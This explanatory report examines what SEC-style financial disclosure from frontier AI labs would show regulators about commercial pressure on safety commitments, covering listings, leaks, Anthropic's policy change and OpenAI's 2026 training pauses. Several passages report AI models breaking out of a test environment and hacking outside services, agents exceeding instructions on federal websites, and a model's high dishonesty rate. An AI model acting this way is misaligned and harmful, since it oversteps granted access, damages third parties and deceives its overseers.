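# What financial disclosure from private frontier AI labs would tell regulators about safety pressures

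## What can regulators see of a frontier lab's finances today?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The leading ones have published safety commitments, which are promises to test, limit, delay or secure a model when its risks are high. Keeping these promises costs money, because a model held back for more testing earns nothing while rivals keep selling theirs. Commercial pressure is any financial or competitive reason for a lab to weaken, rush or drop a safety commitment, and some of it should show in the lab's accounts. In the United States, companies that sell shares to the public must publish their accounts under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. Private companies, whose shares do not trade publicly, usually have no such duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three best-known American companies founded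 to build frontier models, were all private until 2026.

Two of the three have since reached the stock market: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in its own right, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, as part of SpaceX. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading on the Nasdaq exchange was due to start on 19 November 2026, the day after the SEC cleared the offering (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public), according to CBS News, in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Elon Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX four months before that, and Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, calls SpaceX a "rocket and AI company".

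Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have also been part of listed groups for years, but their parent companies report for the whole group. Alphabet, which owns Google, has put part of the cost of developing general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", alongside other central costs. Meta has included most of its AI spending in the segment that contains Facebook and Instagram. Readers can learn what each group spends on data centres, but not much about whether its AI lab earns enough to cover its costs.

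That leaves OpenAI, which announced on 8 June 2026 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its listing documents. The company explained that it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak, in a statement that ABC News carried in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It added that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and it had not disclosed how much money it was making.

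The listing has since slipped, and the reported reasons differ. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026, saying that it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety" and that the company felt no pressure to list (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In the same article, Garfinkle wondered whether distant dangers were easier to talk about than present troubles. By December the date had moved to the first half of 2027, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, linked the delay to Anthropic's IPO and investors' doubts about OpenAI's valuation. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety or money weighed more, and the accounts that would help them judge are in the draft that the public cannot read.

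### What a listed company must publish

A company that lists in the United States takes on a calendar of documents, all of which the SEC posts online.

| Document | When it is due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus (Form S-1) | Before the first sale of shares to the public | Audited accounts for recent years, the business, risk factors, major contracts, ownership |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Once a year | Audited accounts, management's discussion, risk factors, legal proceedings |
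| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | After each of the first three quarters | Unaudited accounts and an updated management's discussion |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Generally within four business days of certain events | Big agreements, bankruptcy, a change of auditor, a serious cyberattack |
| Proxy statement | Before the yearly shareholders' meeting | Executive pay, directors, deals with insiders |

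Some of these parts reveal more about commercial pressure than others. Audited accounts are figures that an outside accounting firm has checked, and their notes often reveal more than the headline totals. In the management's discussion, executives must explain the results and describe known trends and cash needs. For a frontier lab, that includes its larger compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future computing capacity, often whether or not the lab uses it. Risk factors list what could go wrong, but lawyers tend to write them broadly enough to cover almost anything. The rules on related-party deals cover transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a large shareholder has a material interest. Such deals are unusually important in AI, where a firm may own part of a lab and also sell it chips or computing time.

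Materiality is the overarching test for what a company must disclose. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two US Supreme Court decisions. Under *TSC v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, a company must weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its size. A company may well need to disclose a 5% chance of losing a customer that accounts for half its sales, but probably not a 50% chance of a small fine.

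For a lab inside a big group, materiality is judged against the whole group, so a failed model that would wreck a company like Anthropic could be a modest disappointment at Alphabet. Materiality also depends on what matters to investors, so a safety team could lose half its staff without the loss being material if nobody expects it to affect the share price.

How often companies report could also change. President Trump proposed in 2025 that listed companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Strauss and colleagues thought frequency mattered less than what counts as material, and argued that if quarterly reports end, companies should have to disclose more in their annual reports and when something important happens. Six months still seems a long time to wait for the accounts of a lab that spends billions of dollars a month.

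A private company can follow much of this discipline voluntarily. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in April 2026 that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance by measuring revenue the way a listed firm must, according to ABC News. That may be true, but she also described listing as the moment when "people are checking your balance sheet", and voluntary compliance does not provide that outside check.

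### What a confidential draft shows the SEC

In June, OpenAI sent the SEC a draft registration statement, in effect an unfinished prospectus, which the agency's staff review in private. Congress created this procedure in 2012 for "emerging growth companies", which now include firms with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. In 2017 the SEC opened it to every company planning an IPO, and in March 2025 it widened the procedure again, according to the law firm Debevoise in *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025).

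The staff receive a nearly complete draft. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of staff answers to companies' questions, lists what the draft may omit. Nobody at the company has to sign it, the auditor need not yet consent to the use of its name, and a signed audit report is required only with the first public filing. A company may also leave out financial information that it reasonably believes the rules will not require by the time it files publicly. The staff then send comments, and the company answers and revises the draft, which can take several rounds.

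The public sees none of this until the company decides to go ahead. It must then publish the registration statement and all its drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. The SEC releases its staff's comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after it clears the offering. If a company abandons its plan before it has to publish, its draft may never become public.

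OpenAI is much too large to count as an emerging growth company, so its draft falls under the SEC's own policy and lacks the confidentiality that Congress wrote into law for smaller firms. The SEC staff advise companies in this position to consider formally requesting confidential treatment. They also caution that a public statement about an offering may affect whether the agency can refuse a freedom-of-information request for the draft, and OpenAI made such a statement in June. The weaker protection probably matters little in practice, since a separate exemption covers confidential business information.

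The SEC has most likely had a fairly full set of OpenAI's accounts for six months. The figures may be out of date, since accounts in a draft sent in early June would normally stop at the end of March, and OpenAI has less reason to update them quickly now that its listing has moved to 2027. The SEC's review is also of limited use here, because staff read a draft to judge whether investors would get the information the rules require. They have no reason to ask whether OpenAI could afford to hold back a model for three months.

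### How very large companies stay private

Companies usually enter the reporting system by selling shares to the public. The other way in is Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1964 and which can apply even if a company doesn't want it to. It requires a company to register its shares with the SEC, and so start publishing reports, once enough people own them. Moini stresses in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that registering is different from listing. A registered company files annual and quarterly reports even if its shares never trade on an exchange.

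Whether a company must register with the SEC depends partly on its number of "holders of record", roughly the names on its own list of shareholders. Before 2012, a company had to register once it had 500 of them and more than $1 million in assets, and it could leave the system if the number later fell below 300, according to the SEC's proposal for new rules. (The agency had in practice already raised the asset figure to $10 million.) The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 changed these thresholds. A company other than a bank must now register if it has more than $10 million in assets and its shares have either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not "accredited investors", according to the press release for the final rules (SEC, 2016). Accredited investors include institutions and wealthy individuals, such as anyone with more than $1 million besides their home. The company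 counts its holders on the last day of its financial year and has 120 days to register if it meets the threshold.

Who is left out of the shareholder count matters more than the higher number. People who received their shares as pay do not count if the company issued them under the usual exemptions. Strauss and colleagues point out that a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a shell that pools many people's money into a single investment, counts as one shareholder.

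Suppose a lab has 150 funds and companies that own shares directly, 3,000 current and former employees who received stock as pay, and 20 SPVs that each pool money from 100 rich individuals. About 5,150 people and firms then have a stake in the lab, but the legal count is 170. Under the rules before 2012, it would have been 3,170, more than six times the old limit.

In this example, the employee exemption is almost the only reason the company can avoid registration. SPVs get more of the blame in public debate, but they predate the JOBS Act. Goldman Sachs planned one for Facebook shares in January 2011. SEC rules also require a company to count the underlying owners as shareholders if it knows someone is using a form of ownership mainly to avoid registration, though it is hard to prove what a company knew.

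Strauss and colleagues argue that the old rule forced Google and Facebook onto the stock market and that undoing the 2012 changes would force today's private labs to follow. That is probably right for a lab with thousands of employees who hold shares, but it is less clear that the old rule would work for long. Regulation D, another set of exemptions, lets a company raise unlimited sums from accredited investors without registering, and a few very large investors can now supply amounts that companies once had to raise from the public. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in 2026, according to Kitson, which is more than Anthropic raised in its record flotation. A company that can raise that much privately could pay its staff in something other than shares and keep its number of shareholders low.

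Moini goes further and argues that the number of shareholders is the wrong thing to measure. A lab could have 200 institutional owners, a $500 billion valuation and a million business customers and still fall below the shareholder threshold. Moini would add triggers based on measures such as valuation or revenue, but concedes that it is reasonable to oppose them in most industries, since Cargill, Koch and Mars are huge and private, and the country is fine. Moini would treat labs differently because of how many other businesses now run on their models. This argument is about economic dependence, and Moini says explicitly that securities law is the wrong tool for regulating AI safety.

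Even a lab that had to register could at first keep its draft registration statement from the public. The accounting firm BDO reports in *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements* that confidential review now extends to first registrations under section 12(g).

### What reaches outsiders anyway

Private accounts leak most when a company is raising money, because many possible investors see its figures then. A typical example is the December report by Kitson, which gives a quarterly operating loss, a 70% rise in annualized revenue in the third quarter and a revenue forecast for 2027. Annualized revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year (one month's sales times twelve, say), not revenue earned in a year. Kitson took the story from the *Financial Times*, apparently by way of another outlet, Business AM, and noted that critics were already questioning OpenAI's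 "ambiguous annualised figures". A day earlier EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), had printed the same fundraising targets without giving any source, so the two articles don't count as separate evidence. Leaks nearly always lack the notes to the accounts, which would show how the company defines revenue, what it has promised to pay and when, and whether an auditor has looked at any of the figures. The person leaking may also want the funding round to succeed or fail.

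Labs' publicly listed partners provide firmer numbers, though indirectly. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and in 2025 accounted for it by the equity method, which means it recorded its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. For July to September 2025, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Dividing that by Microsoft's stake of about 27% gives a quarterly loss for OpenAI of about $11.5 billion. Using 32.5%, the stake before OpenAI's latest funding rounds diluted it, gives $9.5 billion. Both estimates ignore tax. They show that the loss was very large, but not what caused it.

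SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, records its OpenAI stake at fair value, an estimate of what the stake would sell for. Its profit for the same quarter more than doubled from a year earlier, largely because OpenAI's valuation had risen. Both partners followed the accounting rules, even though SoftBank booked a large gain on OpenAI and the other partner booked a large loss. Someone who read only SoftBank's report would have seen no sign of financial strain at OpenAI.

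Suppliers' reports come closer to what a safety regulator would want, because a lab's commitment to buy compute is future revenue for its supplier. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. Smaller deals appear in current reports. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 such filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that they dealt almost exclusively with commercial ventures, including commitments for cloud and computing capacity. But a supplier has little reason to publish the year-by-year payment schedule or the terms on which a lab could withdraw, and without those it is hard to know how binding a commitment is.

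Lawsuits sometimes bring out financial figures under oath. When Anthropic, then still private, sued the US government in March 2026 over its treatment as a supply-chain risk, its chief financial officer stated in a court declaration that the company had earned more than $5 billion in revenue since it began selling its models. Moini gives Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 as $19 billion. Both figures can be right because sales were growing extremely fast, but they give very different impressions of how much money had come in. Regulators can't count on court records, however, because they contain only what the dispute happens to require, for one date, and parties can ask a judge to seal the rest. In May 2026, for example, a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. His suit was about the company's conversion into a for-profit business, so nobody had to prove how many months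 OpenAI's cash would last.

Britain requires more disclosure from private companies than the United States does. Nearly all private companies there must file yearly accounts at Companies House, the public register, generally within nine months of the end of their financial year. But the accounts of a lab's British subsidiary can reveal little about the finances of the whole group. DeepMind's UK company went from a loss of about £477 million in 2019 to a profit of about £44 million in 2020, chiefly because its revenue roughly tripled. That revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the change reflected what Alphabet chose to pay its own subsidiary. The British subsidiaries of American labs also file only for themselves. Their accounts typically show local wages and a fee from the parent, but not the compute contracts and debts, which are normally held elsewhere.

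AI safety laws do little to fill these gaps. California's law on frontier models and the European Union's AI Act require developers to report on their models' risks, their safety procedures and serious incidents. The laws use financial figures mostly to set thresholds and penalties. California imposes the fullest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and the EU caps fines based on turnover. Neither law requires regular reports of a lab's cash or compute commitments. An official in California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, can look up Anthropic's accounts because Anthropic decided to sell shares. For OpenAI, the same official has to rely on press reports and estimates based on Microsoft's results.

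## How could commercial pressure weaken a lab's safety commitments?

Even an official with OpenAI's full accounts would need to know what to look for in them. Losses and other commercial pressures weaken a safety commitment only when they lead someone to release a model early, take computers away from testing or rewrite a promise. That person may act because the lab is running out of money, because a rival is pulling ahead, because a contract pays out only if something happens by a certain date, or because they own shares that will be worth more if the model ships. These four pressures often overlap, but they would leave different evidence, only some of which would be in the accounts.

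### Running short of money

Financial strain is the commercial pressure a lab faces when it is running short of money to pay what it owes. This can happen when a lab commits to buying compute years in advance, assuming that its sales will keep growing. If sales fall short, the lab still has to pay for the compute. It must then raise or earn more money, and both are easier with a new product. If a finished model is waiting for its last safety tests, releasing it before they are finished is probably the quickest way to bring in money.

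Suppose two labs each spend $2 billion a month more than they take in, and each has a new model that would bring in $1 billion a month. Three more months of testing would cost each lab $3 billion in lost revenue. A lab with $40 billion in the bank has a runway (the time before its cash runs out at the current rate of spending) of 20 months and can absorb the delay. A lab with $5 billion has a runway of two and a half months and would run out of money before the tests finished.

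Safety work also competes with everything else for the budget, and it can use enough staff and computing power to be a tempting place to cut. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected that one of its security standards would need 5–10% of employees to work on security or something close to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring models for signs of dangerous behaviour during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

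A lab short of money would probably first cut work that outsiders wouldn't miss for a while, such as an extra round of outside testing or research into making future models behave as intended (alignment). It would be slower to cut the filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon, because users and journalists would soon notice. The lab's finance department would see the shortage first, and safety researchers would notice when they could no longer get computing time. A regulator who received the lab's cash balance and payment schedule could see it almost as early as the finance department. Airlines, factories and mines provide some evidence on whether financial trouble leads to such cuts, though an airline in trouble usually can't raise money from private investors as easily as OpenAI has.

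### Losing ground to rivals

Even a rich lab can feel competitive pressure, because it comes from fear of losing ground to rivals. When a rival releases a better model, many business customers can switch to it with small changes to their software. A lab that holds back its own new model may lose those sales, along with researchers and investors who want to be with the leader. Its executives can tell themselves, sometimes correctly, that the delay protects nobody because the public already faces the same danger from the rival's model.

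In 2025, two labs wrote into their policies that they might weaken their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a new line in OpenAI's safety framework, in which OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic wrote in a similar footnote that if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the US government to act.

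A lab under competitive pressure is likely to start by dropping a safety requirement or reading it less strictly. Changing a policy document costs almost nothing, takes effect at once and doesn't require a change to the budget. The people best placed to notice are employees and outsiders who compare each version of a policy with the last, such as the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Financial accounts help much less, because they record the sales a lab has made, while competitive pressure concerns the sales it might lose.

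### Payments with conditions attached

Investors sometimes attach conditions to the money they promise. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total would have dropped to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI meeting certain conditions. According to press reports, one way to meet them was to list on the stock market.

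A condition like this can make a delay much more expensive. Normally, a month of extra testing costs the lab a month of sales from the new model. If that month takes the lab past a deadline, it can cost the whole payment, so the pressure is greatest in the last few weeks. Final safety tests tend to come at the end of a project, so they are an obvious thing to shorten. A revenue target that the lab could reach only by launching a model before the end of the quarter would create the same pressure.

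SoftBank's condition applied instead to OpenAI's legal structure, in which a non-profit board controlled the business partly so that it could put safety ahead of profit. It is unclear whether any lab has a contract that ties money to a model's release date, so this route is plausible but unproven. Anthropic, at least, seems to think that contracts and safety can conflict. Its 2025 policy and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that replaced it both have the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, review major contracts for consistency with it. Lawyers and finance staff would also know about a clause tying money to a release date. A regulator would have to read the contract, since the conditions can't be inferred from a company's total funding.

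### Shares and bonuses

Labs pay many of their employees partly in shares. While a lab is private, employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, and postponing a launch just before a sale could cost some of them a lot of money. This can affect safety decisions even when everyone acts in good faith, because safety tests often give unclear results and people tend to be convinced by the reading that benefits them. Borderline judgements would suffer first, such as whether a model has become capable enough to need stronger protection.

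The people who make these judgements are often among those with the most at stake. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, but top management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic sensibly bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, but it has no matching rule for the two executives, and could hardly have one because technology companies usually pay people partly in equity.

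Junior safety staff would notice if a test result was interpreted too generously, but they own shares too, which may discourage them from speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an exit agreement promising not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements in a way that discourages people from raising safety concerns.

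Shares can also make people more careful, because someone who can't sell for years has good reason to fear a disaster. A listed company must publish the shareholdings of its directors and top executives, but not those of the researchers who run safety tests. If private labs had to do the same, a regulator could estimate how much their directors and executives would gain from a launch.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

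The clearest change to a safety commitment so far came from Anthropic, whose sales were rising fast. It introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the policy's central promise as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic called its sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, includes measures against the theft of a model and against its use in making biological or chemical weapons.

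Anthropic replaced this promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training needs protections that aren't ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong protections |
| A close rival goes ahead without strong protections | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | No promise to delay |
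| Plans for better protections | Requirements, though largely undefined above ASL-3 | Published goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reports to the public | Summaries of test results and protections when a model comes out | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The second row matters most because people worry about a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that situation, the new policy leaves a delay to Anthropic's discretion. The old footnote already let the company lower its requirements, so the change is smaller than some headlines implied. But under version 2.2 Anthropic had to pause unless it deliberately lowered them, whereas under version 3.0 it can carry on unless it has strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic had not restored the promise to pause by July, when version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)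 repeated that the company "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change mostly to circumstances outside the company. It said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections for more capable models, citing a RAND report that judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It added that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but had chosen to admit the problem instead.

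Anthropic's underlying argument was about collective action. It wrote that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet.

Critics saw the same facts as evidence of commercial pressure. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites two of Anthropic's own people. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the *Wall Street Journal* had oversimplified by blaming competition but wasn't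 wrong. He also reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its word.

Karnofsky's remark can also support the new policy. A rule that stops the company whenever a test comes out badly gives everyone a reason to make sure tests come out well. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. A policy that doesn't require the company to stop after a bad result may still produce franker risk reports. Those reports are worth more than a promise to stop only if someone can act on them, and in most countries nobody has clear power to do so.

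Even if one accepts every reason Anthropic gave for the change, it was responding to competitive pressure, not a lack of money. Twelve days earlier, the company had announced that it had raised $30 billion, and its annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion. It also described the cost of the ASL-3 protections it had already promised as reasonable. But it said it could not stop while others continued.

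### OpenAI holds back a model while losing money

OpenAI's behaviour later in 2026 is evidence against this. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

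OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause came just after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. It lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing releases.

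During that pause, OpenAI also shelved a nearly finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour.

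OpenAI did not release the model even though it was losing billions of dollars a quarter, which suggests that losses do not reliably weaken safety commitments. But OpenAI had raised $122 billion that year, so its financial strain may have been modest despite the losses.

The pauses may also have cost OpenAI less than they seem to have. Work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause, so the company kept selling its existing products. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription to preserve capacity. A company that is turning customers away can probably use at least some of the computers freed by a paused training run. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers didn't wait long for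 a successor to the shelved model.

OpenAI had reasons for caution that were largely unrelated to its finances. Its models had broken into other companies' systems, and its own researchers had raised the alarm. It announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Another embarrassing incident could have harmed the company more than a late launch would.

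Competition with other labs still mattered. Altman told employees in September that he was open to coordinating a pause with rivals, although Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. Anthropic had declined to follow OpenAI's example in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

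### Tests cut short

In the best-documented case of hurried testing, the *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. By comparison, the company had said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023. Some of the difference is reasonable, since GPT-4o was a smaller step forward. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it hurried partly to launch before its rival's event.

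More recent disputes are about which tests or protections were required. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes how Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, in February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance, but it first said that the old ones still applied, and later said that it had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model before it was announced.

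In August 2025 xAI committed not to release any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models.

Gallagher's third example is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026. OpenAI rated the model's hacking abilities as high, which under its framework should have triggered protections against misbehaviour by the model itself. The company released the model without clearly meeting that standard and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Two outside analysts, one of them Mowshowitz, disagreed.

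Gallagher's complaints about Google, xAI and OpenAI are much alike, although Google belongs to one of the most profitable companies in the world and the other two were losing money. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so it may read ambiguous cases harshly. OpenAI was losing money both in February, when it gave itself the benefit of the doubt, and in September, when it held a model back. Its models had hacked several companies between those dates, which explains the change better than anything in its finances.

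### What the accounts would have shown

In 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and OpenAI shelved a model. If regulators had received full accounts from every lab early that year, anyone using them to predict these decisions would probably have expected the reverse. Anthropic would have looked like one of the safer labs because it had plenty of cash and its sales were growing extremely fast, while OpenAI would have looked like the one to worry about.

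Two companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic might have changed its policy anyway once its models neared the old thresholds. Still, financial strain and competitive pressure can move in opposite directions, because growth lengthens a lab's runway but also gives it more to lose by falling behind. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion, so losing a tenth of its sales to a rival would have cost it around $8 million a month. In early 2026, when annualized revenue was $19 billion, losing the same share would have cost nearly $160 million a month.

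A regulator could reasonably treat it as a warning if a lab is close to running out of cash, but should not be reassured by ample reserves. Competitive pressure is more likely to appear in policy documents and test schedules than in a balance sheet. During the fastest growth in its history, Anthropic wrote that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

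### Does safety sell?

A more hopeful view of revenue is that business customers want safe models and will pay for them. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems needs the agent to stay within its permissions and protect confidential information. The persistence that worried OpenAI's researchers in GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a product defect as well as a danger to the public. On this view, a lab that sells mainly to companies has a commercial reason to keep its commitments, and more revenue pays for more safety research.

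Anthropic's record gives some support to the idea that customers will pay for safety. The company switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when its annualized revenue was about $3 billion, and by early 2026 revenue had grown roughly sixfold. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, the model most capable of hacking, and its head of product management called this "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Neither fact proves that customers were paying for safety, since they may simply have liked the models, but strict protections clearly didn't stop the company from growing.

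Anthropic has also argued that one company's caution can spread to others. Its original policy aimed partly to encourage a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards, and Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Gallagher's examples suggest that companies find it easier to adopt such policies than to follow them.

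Customers pay for safety that protects them and have much less reason to pay for measures that protect strangers. A bank choosing a coding agent will ask whether the agent might delete a database, but it is unlikely to ask whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model. Some measures that protect strangers also get in customers' way. For example, a filter against biological weapons will occasionally refuse a legitimate question from a drug company. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that when several temporary safeguards were good enough, it would choose the one that changed the customer's experience least. That is reasonable, but it shows that the company expected some safeguards to annoy customers.

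## Does financial trouble predict safety failures in other industries?

A regulator who asks for a lab's accounts on safety grounds assumes that a company's finances are related to its safety. Data from two AI labs in a single year are not enough to test that assumption, but economists have tested it on airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants, which have far more companies and decades of accident records. They have mostly found that accidents become somewhat more common when companies are short of money. Some, however, found more accidents when business is booming or when a company only just meets a profit target, and those results may matter more for AI labs.

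### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) the year before. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. These are hard to hide, so the counts are reliable. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures.

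Low profits and accidents could go together even if low profits don't make airlines less safe. Crashes are expensive, so the accidents could be causing the losses, which is why Rose used the previous year's profits. Bad managers might also be bad at both making money and keeping aircraft safe. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own average over the period, so that an airline that was always badly run couldn't produce the result, and the link got stronger. This is fairly good evidence that low profits themselves make accidents more likely, though managers who became worse at both during the period could still produce the link.

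The 7.4% estimate is less certain than it sounds. Even with nearly 1,000 accidents across the airlines, the basic estimate was only 1.8 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. Earlier studies, which covered fewer airlines and fewer years, had found little connection.

The link also seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, with no clear effect on accidents for the largest. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. Rose also looked at less serious incidents, such as near misses. Among small and medium-sized airlines, higher profits again went with fewer incidents, but the more profitable large airlines reported more of them. Those airlines may really have been less safe, or they may have been more candid, since a careful airline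 is likely to report more of what goes wrong.

### Factories short of cash

Factory injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so researchers have more data on them. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009, for a total of 43,721 yearly observations of individual workplaces. When a firm's debt-to-assets ratio was 22 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were correlated with a firm's past debt but not its future debt, which is evidence against injuries causing the debt.

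Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared in comparisons of the same workplace over time. Cash-rich firms may simply have been safer all along.

Safety spending is a natural thing to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Safety managers repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that budgets held them back. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

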